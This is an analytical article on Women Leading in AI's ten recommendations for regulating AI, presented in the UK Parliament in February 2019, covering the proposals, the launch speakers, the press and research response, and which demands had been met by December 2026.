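# Women Leading in AI's 2019 principles: the launch at the UK Parliament and the response

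## What did Women Leading in AI ask Parliament to do?

Women Leading in AI (WLinAI) is a British network of women from technology, science, politics, business and think tanks. In February 2019 it presented ten recommendations for regulating artificial intelligence at a meeting in the UK Parliament, under the title "10 Principles of Responsible AI". The network asked for compulsory assessments, payments from employers and a regulator with the power to fine, most of which would have needed new law. By contrast, many of the AI principles that companies and institutes issued in those years were statements of values that a firm could sign without changing much.

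Women Leading in AI began inside the Fabian Women's Network, a group within the Fabian Society, a think tank affiliated to the Labour Party. Ivana Bartoletti, who chaired the group, wrote a Guardian article in March 2018 urging women to help shape AI. She co-founded Women Leading in AI that year with Allison Gardner, who taught at Keele University, according to Finding Ada's *Dr Allison Gardner*. Gardner organised the first conference, which Bartoletti chaired, at the London School of Economics on 22 May 2018. Much of the discussion was about work, according to Digital Jersey's *Meet the female leaders and influencers of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Catherine Colebrook, chief economist at the think tank IPPR, cited research suggesting that women are less likely to look for different jobs, which would leave them exposed as automation spreads through low-skilled work.

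Two select committees (groups of MPs or peers that investigate a subject and report to Parliament) examined similar questions that spring. *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, came out on 16 April 2018. The peers wanted ethics at the centre of British AI and, as Legal IT Insider's *AI in the UK* reported, a code of conduct across all sectors. They saw no need for an AI regulator, as the law firm Bird & Bird noted in *Artificial intelligence in the UK*. *Algorithms in decision-making*, by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, followed on 23 May, the day after the conference. The MPs were more specific about methods. They wanted the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), the government's new advisory body on data and AI, to compare audits, certificates, codes and ethics boards and advise on which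 to put first.

So most of the tools on the network's list were already being discussed. The network added a call to make them compulsory and to create the regulator that the peers had thought unnecessary.

Best Practice AI, a London advisory firm that attended the launch, reproduces the recommendations in *Women Leading in AI puts forth 10 principles for responsible AI*. Winfield (2019), a professor of robot ethics, lists them with the same wording in *An Updated Round Up of Ethical Principles of Robotics and AI*. Each recommendation is a sentence or two long. Bartoletti explained the motive in remarks included in 7wData's *Women Leading In AI (WLinAI) Demand Tough Controls On Discriminatory Algorithms* (2019), saying that society had to "stop churning out algorithms which discriminate against women and minorities" and that politicians had to set the rules.

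### Oversight, with medicines as the model

The first recommendation is to regulate the deployment of AI in a way that mirrors the regulation of pharmaceuticals. It gives no detail beyond that comparison.

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in Britain must first obtain a licence. It tests the substance in the laboratory and usually in animals, then in people, in trials of increasing size, and submits evidence on quality, safety and efficacy. The regulator weighs benefit against risk for a particular use in particular patients. Once the medicine is on sale, the company must collect and report suspected side effects, which doctors and patients can also report. It must notify the regulator of changes to the product and get advance approval for significant ones. The regulator can restrict, suspend or withdraw the licence.

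Some of this fits AI well. A patient with a headache cannot tell whether the pill caused it, and a rejected job applicant who sees only one decision cannot tell whether the software rejects women more often. Both harms show up only across many cases, and the seller is best placed to look for them. The regime would also have covered fields with little other regulation. A witness told UK Parliament that very few rules govern the development or sale of AI outside safety domains like medicine, and that recruitment has no regulator for AI.

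The comparison with medicines fits worse on the question of what the regulator would approve. A tablet has the same composition in every pharmacy, but researchers at the Horizon Digital Economy Research Institute told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that developers reuse one algorithm in many contexts and train it on different data, so that "there is no one point at which the code and data are viewed together". A drug trial also has an agreed outcome, such as survival, while employers disagree about what a good hire is. The range of AI products is also enormous, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on data and AI, has argued that the regulatory questions vary considerably between domains. A licensing regime for "AI" would need a threshold to exclude trivial software, and the first recommendation doesn't include one.

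Medicines rules could probably work for software even though it changes after release, which people often raise as the fatal objection. Medicines law already separates changes a company can simply report from those that need fresh approval, and a regulator could treat retraining a model like a new manufacturing process. Someone would still have to define a significant change, which is hard for a system that updates every night. Anna Thomas, a witness on a data protection bill in 2023, asked for continuing monitoring "because AI changes", in evidence that Parallel Parliament reproduces. On balance, the medicines rules that apply after sale transfer to software more easily than those that apply before it.

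The second recommendation was to create a regulatory function to work alongside the CDEI and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. This function would audit algorithms, investigate individuals' complaints, and issue notices and fines for breaches of equality law, human rights law and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that took effect in May 2018. It would also publish guidance and make sure that algorithms were open to public scrutiny, with full explanations for users.

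By 2019 the ICO could already do much of this. It could take complaints, demand information, carry out compulsory audits of how an organisation handled personal data, order it to stop, and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The new function would therefore mostly have duplicated the ICO on data protection, and two bodies might have fined the same company for the same breach.

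The main addition was equality law, because the ICO does not enforce the Equality Act. The Equality and Human Rights Commission does, but it could not fine an employer for discriminating. A body that could both inspect an algorithm and penalise any discrimination it found there would have been new in Britain. Public scrutiny of algorithms would also have gone beyond the ICO's remit. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had preferred a slower route, in which the ICO and the CDEI would review what each sector's regulator was doing and the ICO would then assess whether it needed more powers. The ICO was also developing its own AI auditing framework and called for views on it in March 2019, according to SCL's *ICO consults on their AI auditing framework draft guidance* (2020).

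### A certificate, and a reward for holding it

The third recommendation is for a Certificate of Fairness for AI systems, which companies would display with a kite mark, a British symbol for products that meet a standard. The sixth would offer certified companies "reduced liability" as an incentive. Certification was a fairly unusual demand at the time. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) compared AI guidelines and counted four that called for certification and ten that called for explainability.

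The criteria for fairness would come from "industry level", by analogy with food labelling. This could mean separate criteria for each industry, or criteria that industry writes for itself. Separate criteria would be reasonable because lenders, hospitals and recruiters work with different data and make different kinds of mistake. Letting industry write them would also be reasonable, because the people who run the systems often know best where they fail. The worry is that companies would write a test they could already pass. Digital Jersey's account of the 2018 conference mentions Enron, which had a code of ethics and ignored it. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a survey of 84 sets of AI guidelines, noted a suspicion that companies use soft policy of this kind to avoid regulation altogether. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Global group of experts advises on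 concrete steps*, a later expert group on AI certification wanted government to lead on setting the objectives.

Food labelling is an odd precedent for leaving the criteria to industry, since the law fixes most of what a food label must declare. The Information Commissioner had described to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee a version with oversight, in which trade associations draft a code, the ICO approves it, and an accredited body monitors compliance. That would keep industry's expertise and remove the worst of the conflict of interest. The recommendation allows this arrangement but doesn't require it.

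Reduced liability is the weakest of the ten recommendations. The argument for it is that the certificate looks voluntary, audits cost money, and few firms would volunteer without a reward. An employer that bought a certified tool in good faith also has some claim to leniency. Pavel Klimov of the Law Society's technology group warned the same MPs that strict liability could make "innocent users" liable for losses they would not normally bear. But the recommendation does not specify which liability would shrink. Reducing a regulator's fine would cost the public a little money, while reducing compensation would take money from the person the system harmed. Reduced liability would also give a company less reason to keep looking for faults after certification, when changing software most needs watching.

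The medicines model doesn't support it either, because a licence does not release a drug company from liability for a defective product. Winfield himself had told the Lords committee that designers, manufacturers, owners and operators should be held responsible for AI as they are for a car that fails. A narrower scheme would keep most of the incentive by lowering fines for firms that monitor and report problems, while still requiring full compensation for anyone harmed.

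### What people would have a right to know

The fourth recommendation would make algorithm impact assessments compulsory for organisations whose AI systems significantly affect individuals. These assessments set out in writing how an automated system may affect people. The GDPR already required a similar document, a data protection impact assessment, wherever processing personal data posed a high risk. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee called those assessments an essential safeguard and wanted organisations to publish them, at least in summary. The MPs also doubted that regulators had enough legal power to make an organisation write one or improve a poor one.

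The network's version makes most sense as an assessment of more than data protection. In her 2023 evidence, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill (First sitting)*, Thomas described one that could also cover equality of opportunity and differences in outcome. The recommendation doesn't specify what the assessment should contain, require publication, or set a deadline. The missing deadline matters a lot because an assessment written after launch can only record the damage. Responsible AI UK (2026) has since proposed requiring equality assessments before deployment.

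Under the fifth recommendation, public bodies that use AI "for particular purposes" would have to tell citizens that a machine made the decision, explain how, and set out what would need to change for the person to get a different outcome. Researchers call this last item a counterfactual explanation. An example is "you would have qualified with two more years of residence". A citizen can use such an explanation without understanding the software, and the public body can give it without disclosing its code.

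The word "machine" weakens the network's demand, because a council could reply that an officer had made the decision. The MPs had pointed out a similar grey area in the GDPR, where a decision no longer counts as automated if an official glances at the software's output and approves it. The duty also covers only the public sector, which leaves out banks, insurers and private employers.

### Work and skills

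The remaining four recommendations concern jobs. Companies would have to publish the impact of AI on their workforce and offer to retrain employees whose jobs they were automating. If they could not redeploy those employees, they would have to pay into a digital skills fund for them. A skills audit would identify the skills workers need for an economy with AI, and an education and training programme would follow from it. The programme would cover data ethics and social responsibility and include a scheme to bring young women and other underrepresented groups into technology.

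These demands connect to the rest of the list. Adrian Weller of the Alan Turing Institute told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that bias can arise because the people who build algorithms do not resemble the wider population, so recruiting more women into the field was partly an anti-bias measure. The retraining demands address Colebrook's worry about women in low-skilled jobs. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *UK can lead ethical AI revolution, House of Lords Committee* reported that the Lords committee had also expected many jobs to disappear and had called for significant government investment in skills. The network wanted employers to pay part of the cost.

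It would be hard to prove that automation caused a job loss. A firm that buys new software and then cuts forty clerks could blame falling orders to avoid the contribution, which is due only when automation is the cause. The recommendations don't specify the contribution rate or who would run the fund or the audit. The company itself would apparently judge whether redeployment was possible.

### An invented example: the CV-screening tool

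In a hypothetical example, a private retailer uses software to screen applications for trainee managers. The tool shortlists 20 of the 200 women who apply (10%) and 60 of the 300 men (20%), so the women's selection rate is 0.5 times the men's. If the tool treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap this wide only about three times in a thousand.

Şimşek (2019), in *Accountable, Responsible and Transparent AI*, recounted one such case, in which Amazon trained a recruiting tool on ten years of CVs and later scrapped it. The tool had marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". Deleting the applicant's sex from the data may not help, because software can pick up proxies for it. Louise Amoore of Durham University told the Commons committee that American court algorithms had picked up proxies for race, such as patterns in postcodes, after their developers removed race from the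 data.

Under a regime like the one for medicines, either the vendor or the retailer would have to show that the tool was fair before the retailer switched it on, but the recommendations do not specify which. The vendor might truthfully report a ratio of 0.9 among another client's applicants. The ratio of 0.5 can be calculated only after these 500 people have applied, so only monitoring the tool in use would reveal it.

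An auditor who did find it would then need a pass mark, and the recommendations contain none. US regulators have long used a rule of thumb of four-fifths: a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact. British equality law has no fixed number. A tribunal considers whether a practice puts women at a particular disadvantage and, if it does, whether the employer can justify it as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. With the shortlist held at 80 places, the choice of standard would change who gets an interview:

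| Standard | Women shortlisted (of 200) | Men shortlisted (of 300) | Rates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's actual result | 20 | 60 | 10% and 20% | 0.50 |
| Four-fifths rule, just met | 28 | 52 | 14% and 17.3% | 0.81 |
| Equal rates | 32 | 48 | 16% and 16% | 1.00 |

The vendor could also dispute the measure. If 40 of the women and 120 of the men hold a qualification that the retailer requires, and everyone on the shortlist holds it, then the tool picked half of the qualified women and half of the qualified men, and the ratio on that measure is 1. An auditor might reply that the job doesn't need the qualification and that requiring it shuts women out. Both calculations are correct, so choosing between them depends on what fairness is taken to mean. The third recommendation leaves that judgement to "industry level", where the vendor's measure has a good chance of being adopted.

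If the retailer wins and the tool gets its certificate, the retailer must still write an impact assessment. The assessment might well include the figure of 0.5, but no recommendation obliges the retailer to act on it. The retailer owes retraining to the staff who used to read the CVs, but much less to the rejected women. The duty to disclose and explain applies to public bodies, so a private retailer need not tell the women that software screened them out. The second recommendation does promise explanations to "users", but the user of a screening tool may well be the retailer. A woman who suspected that software had rejected her could complain to the new regulatory function, though the certificate might reduce any compensation she won.

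If she had applied to a council, she would have had a right to know what would have changed the result. If the council's system had a fault like Amazon's, the truthful answer would have been that removing the word "women's" from her CV would have changed it.

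## Who spoke at the launch, and what did they say?

Women Leading in AI presented the ten recommendations in the UK Parliament on the evening of Wednesday 6 February 2019. Bryson (2025), one of the speakers, gives the exact date in her CV, which links to a Forbes article dated the following day. Winfield, writing that April, also says the meeting took place in Parliament in February. Best Practice AI, which attended, describes a packed venue. None of the three names the room or the host. Such events are often better documented. For example, when an all-party group launched a report on data ethics that May, Policy Connect (2019) listed the day, the hours and the room, which was the Churchill Room of the House of Commons.

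Holding a meeting in Parliament does not mean that Parliament endorses it. Outside groups regularly use rooms there if an MP or peer sponsors the booking, and the sponsor need not agree with the speakers. The government normally replies to a select committee report within two months, but no minister had to reply to the network. Nor was the network an all-party group, in which MPs and peers meet around a shared interest, and even those groups are not official committees (Applied Microbiology International, 2026).

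Speaking at the launch didn't mean endorsing the principles either. Joanna Bryson had commented at the network's policy round table in Parliament on 21 November 2018, eleven weeks before the launch, but according to her CV she was not an author.

### How reliable is the main account?

Best Practice AI lists seven speakers: Ivana Bartoletti, Bryson, Jo Stevens MP, Lord Clement-Jones, Sue Daley, Reema Patel and Roger Taylor. Its short account is the fullest of the evening. The firm arranged it by theme and gave most speakers a sentence or two, nearly all paraphrased.

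The firm sells advice on using AI and ends its write-up by thanking the network for its work, so the account was likely to be friendly. It includes no criticism by any speaker of a particular recommendation. The firm had no obvious reason to misreport who said what, however, and its omissions are a bigger problem. It says each speaker addressed the recommendations, but reports nothing they said about the Certificate of Fairness, reduced liability, impact assessments or the skills fund.

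It also gets names wrong. It calls Lord Clement-Jones "Lord Tim-Clement Jones", and it credits a "Roger Stone", who is not on the firm's own list of speakers, with saying that the UK shouldn't be too disparaging about what it can do to enforce oversight of tech companies. Roger Stone is an American political consultant whose arrest on 25 January 2019 had been widely reported, and the writer almost certainly meant Roger Taylor. Taylor had told MPs much the same thing the day before, in the evidence session published as the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Work of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2019). He complained of a "counsel of despair" that treats AI as a matter for global industries and beyond any one country's reach. He thought countries could do a lot within their own borders.

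Several of the other remarks also fit what the speakers were saying elsewhere in those months, so the gist is probably right even where the wording is the firm's.

### Bias, and who decides what is fair

Bartoletti opened the evening. Outside the network she was a privacy specialist, and in April 2018 PICTFOR's *Women in tech* listed her as head of privacy and data protection at Gemserv, a consultancy. She told the audience that AI changes nothing, and everything. According to the firm, she argued that responsible AI means coming to terms with society's existing inequalities and working out what a fairer world would look like. She presumably meant that AI changes nothing in the sense that the inequalities are older than the software. She may have meant that it changes everything because anyone who builds a system to sort people has to decide what a fair result would be, while a manager reading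 CVs can avoid that decision.

Bryson, a reader in computer science at the University of Bath, said that "data is computation done in advance", the only line the account quotes directly. With a multiplication table, for example, somebody has already done the sums, so the reader only looks up the answer and repeats any mistake in the table. Records of past hiring similarly store the judgements of the people who did the hiring, and software that learns from these records reuses those judgements.

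Bryson had helped to demonstrate this in a 2017 paper in *Science* with Aylin Caliskan and Arvind Narayanan, which showed that software trained on ordinary text picks up human-like biases. One of its examples was Google Translate, which turned a genderless Turkish pronoun into "he" for a doctor and "she" for a nurse. In December 2018, two months before the launch, Google announced a correction that used an example from the paper, according to Bryson.

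In an undated talk from her time at Bath, which DataIQ reported, she also suggested licensing practitioners as countries license architects, and inspecting some products as inspectors check buildings. Auditors could read the code and the logs, or look only at the outcomes, as they do with people. The comparison with buildings arguably suits AI better than the network's comparison with medicines, because inspectors check each building on its own site, and they could likewise check an AI tool separately at each client.

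Roger Taylor, who chaired the CDEI, said at the launch that the people most affected by a decision about fairness do not have an equal share of the power to make it. He also called the regulatory work on bias in AI novel. On 5 February he had told the MPs that the people most affected by a system often get the least chance to express a view before it is deployed. He had also told them that bias has no purely technical answer, because a tester needs some standard for the truth and no data are perfect.

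If Taylor was right, that is another reason not to let industry define fairness for the certificate, though Best Practice AI does not report him drawing this conclusion. The CDEI's approach was to consult the public, including through citizen panels, but Taylor admitted that a budget of £2.5 million for the year would not pay for much work on public awareness.

The firm attributes no remark to Reema Patel of the Ada Lovelace Institute. Two weeks later, on 20 February, she co-convened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI and Gender Workshop* in Cambridge. The subject was clearly close to her work, but this doesn't show what she thought of the ten recommendations.

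### A new regulator, or the existing ones?

The speakers broadly agreed that it was time to move from discussing ethics to acting on it, but they differed over what form regulation should take.

Jo Stevens, a Labour MP on the Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, took the hardest line in the account, saying that time had run out for big tech companies to regulate themselves, given their recent failures to behave ethically. Her committee published its final report on disinformation twelve days later, on 18 February. The report's summary, *Democracy is at risk from the relentless targeting of citizens with disinformation* (2019), called for clear legal liabilities and independent regulation of social media companies. Digital TV Europe's *DCMS committee calls for regulation of online platforms* (2019) reports that the MPs also wanted a compulsory code of ethics and a levy on tech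 companies to pay for the regulator.

That regulator would have dealt with harmful and illegal content on platforms like Facebook. It would have had no reason to examine a retailer's recruitment software or a council's benefits system. Stevens clearly wanted law instead of voluntary codes, and she was still pressing for the promised online harms legislation in July 2020 (Stevens, 2020, *2020 Comments on DCMS Report*). It is less clear whether she also wanted a regulator for AI in general.

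Google's external council on responsible AI was an example of the trouble with voluntary arrangements. Google appointed Bryson to the unpaid council in December 2018. It announced the council on 26 March 2019 and disbanded it about a week later, after an outcry over the membership.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, had chaired the House of Lords committee on AI, which had finished its work by then. At the launch, he argued that regulation can create business opportunities and need not stifle them. His reasoning is clearer in the speech he gave to open a debate on 19 November 2018. In *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)*, Clement-Jones (2018) argued that an ethical approach would lead the public to trust AI and see the benefits of using it, and that this trust would help keep the UK competitive. A hospital, for example, can't get much out of a diagnostic tool if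 patients refuse to let it use their records.

In that speech he also stood by his committee's preference for existing regulators, naming the financial, competition, data protection and communications regulators. The committee's other proposals were also milder than the network's. It wanted government to encourage new ways of auditing datasets, and industry to set up a voluntary scheme for telling consumers when AI makes significant or sensitive decisions about them. The network wanted both auditing and disclosure to be mandatory. Nothing in Best Practice AI's account suggests that he had changed his mind on any of this by February. But he was impatient with the pace. He had told the Lords that people were paying "a great deal of lip service" to ethical AI, and had asked whether the CDEI would have the resources it needed.

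Sue Daley led work on data and AI at techUK, the trade body for British technology companies. She urged the audience to consider whether a regulatory body could come out of an existing institution, to avoid needless complexity and duplicated effort. Some of techUK's members would presumably have faced the audits, so she had an interest in limiting the number of regulators. Her objection was still fair, because the ICO could already do much of what the network wanted on data protection.

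It was also consistent with what Daley had been saying for a year. When techUK (2018) commented on the MPs' algorithms report on 23 May 2018, she wanted the CDEI running as soon as possible, and techUK had already called for more resources for the ICO. The month before, techUK had responded to the Lords report by asking for more coordination and consolidation of existing ethical codes, to help businesses that wanted to do the right thing.

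techUK may have shifted its position slightly by the time of the launch. According to the World Law Group's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, it was among those who told the Lords committee that existing laws were enough. Daley conceded slightly more than that by discussing where a new regulatory body might come from, although she may only have been responding to the proposal in front of her. In an interview on 16 May 2019, published as Archives of IT's *Sue Daley* (2019), the interviewer suggested that technology lobbyists always see sunny uplands. Daley replied that there were "really profound issues", including trust in how organisations use data, and that industry couldn't deal with them alone.

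Taylor made the most developed case against a separate AI regulator in his evidence of 5 February. He told the MPs that AI will turn up in every field, and that the Financial Conduct Authority is responsible for the financial system whether people or machines make the decisions. "You cannot take a chunk of those regulatory responsibilities" that concerns machines, he said, and hand it to somebody else. Lenders, for instance, would then answer to different regulators depending on whether software or a clerk refused a loan. A firm might choose its regulator by having an official approve the software's decision. Taylor preferred a central body that looks across all the sectors, finds the gaps and advises government on how to fill them. He held to this view in *Reflections from Roger Taylor* (Taylor, 2021) when he left the CDEI in June 2021, although by then he was comparing AI to a drug, as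 the network had.

His argument works well for banks, which have a strong regulator of their own, but much less well for recruitment, which has none for AI. Taylor himself told the MPs that employers were widely using AI to sort CVs and that this received less scrutiny than AI in criminal justice. Having a regulator for each sector leaves rejected job applicants in a gap between the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. Daley's suggestion could have closed that gap if Parliament had given one of those two bodies the powers it lacked. The network might have accepted this, since it had asked for a regulatory "function", which need not be a new organisation.

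The CDEI, as then set up, could not have filled the gap, because the UK government had created it on the basis that it would not regulate data and AI itself. Darren Jones, one of the MPs, asked Taylor what power he had to make a government department co-operate. Taylor answered "None", except that he could make the refusal public. His review of algorithmic bias would look at auditing, but it depended on banks and police forces agreeing to take part. He said organisations strongly wanted to share what they were doing, but warned that it was early days.

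Jones described what could happen without such a power. When academics reviewed the ethics of a police force's predictive software, the suppliers called their algorithms commercially sensitive, so the academics received documents with nearly everything blacked out. The police still felt they had completed an ethics review. Taylor agreed that the CDEI would have to work with regulators that can demand information, such as the ICO. He said that if the CDEI ever sought powers of its own, the natural first one would be the power to request information. He thought it was too early to press for that and wanted to test the voluntary approach for a year first.

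## How did the press, industry and researchers respond?

Published responses were few and mostly friendly. Forbes, the American business magazine, ran at least one article, and a few websites carried shorter notices, none of which argued against a particular recommendation. Researchers added the document to their collections of AI ethics principles, although it was mostly a list of actions for government.

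### Press coverage

When Winfield listed the ten recommendations in April 2019, he linked to a Forbes report by Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor at the University of Sheffield. Winfield said it outlined the group, its recommendations and the meeting. Bryson's CV links to a Forbes article dated the day after the launch, which may well be the same one. 7wData also reposted an article called "Women Leading In AI (WLinAI) Demand Tough Controls On Discriminatory Algorithms", without naming the author or the original publisher.

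This could be Sharkey's report. It introduces the network and then turns to the recommendations, in the order Winfield gives. 7wData's copy stops after the first of the ten, so an account of the meeting could have followed. But a reporter covering a meeting in Parliament would normally mention it near the top, and this writer doesn't mention it before the recommendations. I think these are slightly more likely to be two separate articles, but only the original could confirm that, and I couldn't find it by searching the web.

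<br>

The writer starts with three examples of bias, without naming the companies: cloud software that discriminated against women, a search engine accused of ethnic bias in its results for "unprofessional hairstyles", and a social network accused of showing some job adverts only to men. Almost everything after that comes from Women Leading in AI. Bartoletti is the only person quoted, and the writer repeats, unchecked, the claim that the recommendations would suit economies worldwide. The writer assumes that biased software is a problem but doesn't assess whether the ten measures would fix it.

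The examples would have made a good test of the recommendations. A right to complain would do little for a woman who never sees a job advert, because she doesn't know she has anything to complain about. An auditor could find the problem by comparing the men and women who saw the advert. The search engine makes no decision about any particular person, so it might escape the compulsory impact assessments, which cover only systems with a significant effect on individuals. Bartoletti also objected in the article to subservient female virtual assistants, but none of the ten recommendations deals with how an assistant sounds or behaves.

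In *Women Confront AI Discrimination*, a short notice on the website Overture Global, Villegas found the recommendations "quite reasonable as a conversation starter for anyone working in the field of AI". She described them as standards to "encourage thoughtful governance", which understates them, since the network wanted fines and compulsory payments from employers. Using the network's own words, she also highlighted reduced liability for certified companies as a way to encourage good conduct. She raised no objection to this recommendation, although it needed one more than any of the others.

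Web searches find no national newspaper or broadcast report of the launch. This is fairly weak evidence that none existed, since short news items often disappear within seven years or sit behind a paywall. Brexit was due in about seven weeks and took up most of the political news.

### Industry, unions and rights groups

The same searches found no published reply from a large technology company, a union or a rights group, and no answer by the network to any critic. A search on the launch could miss a reply in a newsletter or a consultation response. The lack of replies is also hard to interpret, because companies that disliked the proposals had little reason to attack them while no minister was taking them up, and a union that would have supported them may not have heard of them.

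The clearest praise from business came from Best Practice AI, which thanked the network for "excellent work on actionable guidelines". Its write-up also includes the view, without saying whose it is, that leaving technology unregulated for fear of losing a competitive edge is unsustainable. The firm would probably have gained work from compulsory assessments, and it doesn't speak for the companies that would have paid for them.

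RegHorizon's speaker biography, *Ivana Bartoletti*, makes a stronger claim, describing the network's report as a success with technology leaders, international bodies and the press, who it says supported many of the recommendations. It does not name these supporters or specify which recommendations they supported. It also dates the report to 2018, although the launch was in February 2019. Speakers usually supply their own biographies, so this is best read as the network's view of how its report was received.

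Older documents on Winfield's list give some idea of where industry and unions stood. In its policy recommendations of October 2017, Intel wanted government to help people gain new skills and to reduce discrimination by AI, two aims the network shared. But Intel also wanted government to encourage investment and remove barriers to data, and the list shows no request for a levy on employers. UNI Global Union, an international federation of unions, called in December 2017 for "genderless, unbiased AI" and a just transition for workers. It would probably have liked many of the network's proposals, but it was writing fourteen months before the launch.

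### Does the complaint about empty principles apply?

Winfield reprinted the ten recommendations "without critique", as he did every other entry on his list, which begins with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He headed the entry "10 recommendations", although the network had called them principles. They read more like recommendations, because the network wanted government to introduce, establish or compel something, whereas Google's entry commits the company itself to "be socially beneficial" and "be accountable to people".

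Two months later, before a meeting of the World Economic Forum's AI council, Winfield (2019) put the gap between principles and practice first in *My top three policy and governance issues in AI/ML*. He counted at least 22 sets of ethical principles since January 2017, including those of Google, IBM, Microsoft and Intel, and found it hard to see any evidence that they were making a difference inside those companies. He thought this justified the accusation of ethics-washing, which means publishing ethical principles to look responsible without behaving any differently. A critic could use the same argument against the network.

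The network's document may be one of the 22, since it was on his April list, but the accusation mostly does not apply to it. A company that publishes principles makes a promise about its own conduct, which outsiders can check. The network was asking for rules that would bind others. If Parliament had enacted the fourth recommendation, even a company with no interest in ethics would have had to write an impact assessment.

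The gap between principles and practice is still a fair worry, because a proposed law has no more force than a company's promise until it is enacted. Evidence that the principles were being put into practice would then be in statutes and in what regulators do. The Certificate of Fairness is more open to the original complaint, since industry might set its own test.

Roger Clarke, an Australian consultant, was harsher about AI principles in general. In *Principles for AI*, Clarke (2019) collected 22 documents and observed that they impose no obligations on anyone and that nobody can enforce them. He thought any influence they had would come from "the hovering threat of deep public disquiet". His collection, which he revised two months after the launch, does not include the network's document. His description would have been literally true of the network's document, but a bit unfair to a group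 that was asking for enforceable obligations.

Clarke also scored each document by how many of 50 principles for responsible AI it reflected at least modestly. The European Parliament's robotics recommendations scored 16, while a statement by the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, scored 5, the same as Asimov's laws. This is a reasonable way to measure breadth but not strength, because a sentence in favour of accountability could count the same as a demand for an auditor with the power to fine.

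Winfield's second issue was the shortage of women in AI. He cited estimates that women made up between about 12% and 22% of people working in the field, and called the imbalance dangerous because the products reflect the values of the young, mostly white men who build them. This supports the network's tenth recommendation, on bringing young women into technology. His third issue was the very low pay of people in developing countries who label training data and screen offensive content for subcontractors. The network's workforce proposals don't cover these workers, only employees whose jobs a company automates.

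### How the reviews of AI guidelines classified it

Jobin and colleagues included the ten recommendations in their survey of 84 documents. They found most of the documents through web searches, collections of links or citations, but added this one by hand. They also added every other document they dated to December 2018 or later by hand, including the European Commission expert group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, so the method doesn't mean the recommendations were obscure.

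They recorded no country, date or type of issuer for it, so their count of 14 British documents leaves it out. The network is one of four issuers they could not classify. A group of technologists, academics and business people that grew out of a political society does not clearly count as a company, non-profit or political party, but the missing country is harder to explain.

The survey lists the audience as national and international policy makers. Only ten of the 84 documents addressed the public sector alone, while 24 addressed the issuer's own staff, members or organisation. The ten included two papers by Intel and the Lords committee's report, so asking government to act was unusual among these documents but not unique to campaigners. The survey also found that audits were proposed mainly by data protection offices and non-profit organisations, as they were in the network's second recommendation,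 while private companies tended to suggest technical solutions.

The researchers surveyed the documents for eleven ethical values and found transparency in 73, justice or fairness in 68, and solidarity in only six. This method loses some of what made the network's document different, because it counts the demand for explanations as one more mention of transparency, whether or not a regulator could enforce it. The survey also makes it difficult to compare the network with the Lords committee. The network's entry refers to a summary of its policy proposals, but the researchers used only the section of the peers' report that proposed an AI code and left out the more practical recommendations.

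The other main review, by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard, was smaller. According to the Social Science Research Council's *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, it compared 36 prominent documents and found a growing consensus around eight themes, including privacy and accountability. Women Leading in AI's report was unlikely to be chosen for its prominence, since the network was less than a year old and the report had received little press coverage.

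### The founders' later appearances in 2019

Both co-founders had good platforms later that year. In July Allison Gardner joined a panel at the Gender and Growth Forum of Chatham House, the London foreign affairs institute, according to Keele University's *Keele academic discusses women and AI at Chatham House*. The forum supports the Women 20, a group that advises the G20 governments on women's interests. The Women 20 had published proposals on AI and gender in July 2018, which are among the ten public-sector documents in the survey by Jobin and colleagues. Gardner argued that women were the most likely to suffer from biased AI and should help to find the solutions. She then gave the Undercurrents podcast an interview about preventing bias.

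Journalists also asked Bartoletti for comment. In a September explainer about gender bias, Gary Parkinson Media quoted her as saying that "an algorithm is an opinion expressed in code". On 5 November she spoke at a Westminster policy conference alongside officials from two government departments, a director of Microsoft UK and Roger Taylor of the CDEI. The agenda in Westminster eForum's *The UK's artificial intelligence sector* (2019) lists Taylor in the session on data use and ethics, and Bartoletti in the one on skills, diversity and keeping staff. Her session covered the subject of the last four recommendations, which had received the least attention at the launch.

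The launch may have helped with these invitations, but both women were also professionally qualified for them, Gardner in computing and Bartoletti in privacy. Keele's article describes Gardner as a co-founder of the network and doesn't mention the ten recommendations.

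## Which of the demands have been met?

On 8 February 2019, two days after the launch, an MP asked the government what it was doing to make sure AI complied with equality law. Margot James, the digital minister, replied on 13 February. She pointed to the CDEI, whose first two projects would cover online targeting and bias in algorithmic decisions, and said the Office for AI would work to make the AI workforce more diverse. She didn't promise a regulator, new powers for an existing one or any change in the law.

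Parallel Parliament's copy of the question doesn't name the MP, and neither the question nor the answer mentions Women Leading in AI, so the record doesn't show whether someone at the launch tabled it. MPs were asking about biased software anyway, and another question, about public services, followed on 28 February. Parallel Parliament records that James answered it by pointing to the Data Ethics Framework, a set of principles from June 2018. She had already told the Commons, in a debate that Streetguide reproduces, that the CDEI was "not a new regulator" and would become independent by law once there was parliamentary time. That time was never found, and in 2024 the government renamed the CDEI the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit and kept it inside a department.

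By December 2026 Britain still had no general AI law, and the network's demands had fared very differently:

| Demand | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Approval before use, as for medicines | Absent, except for software that counts as a medical device |
| A regulator that audits algorithms and fines | Law for personal data, absent for equality law |
| Certificate of Fairness with reduced liability | Voluntary standards, no reduced liability |
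| Compulsory impact assessments | Law for data protection, guidance for equality |
| Public bodies disclose and explain | Law for fully automated decisions, government policy for published records |
| Employers report job effects, retrain staff, pay into a fund | Absent |
| Skills audit, training and routes in for women | Government programmes, no legal duty |

### Approval before use

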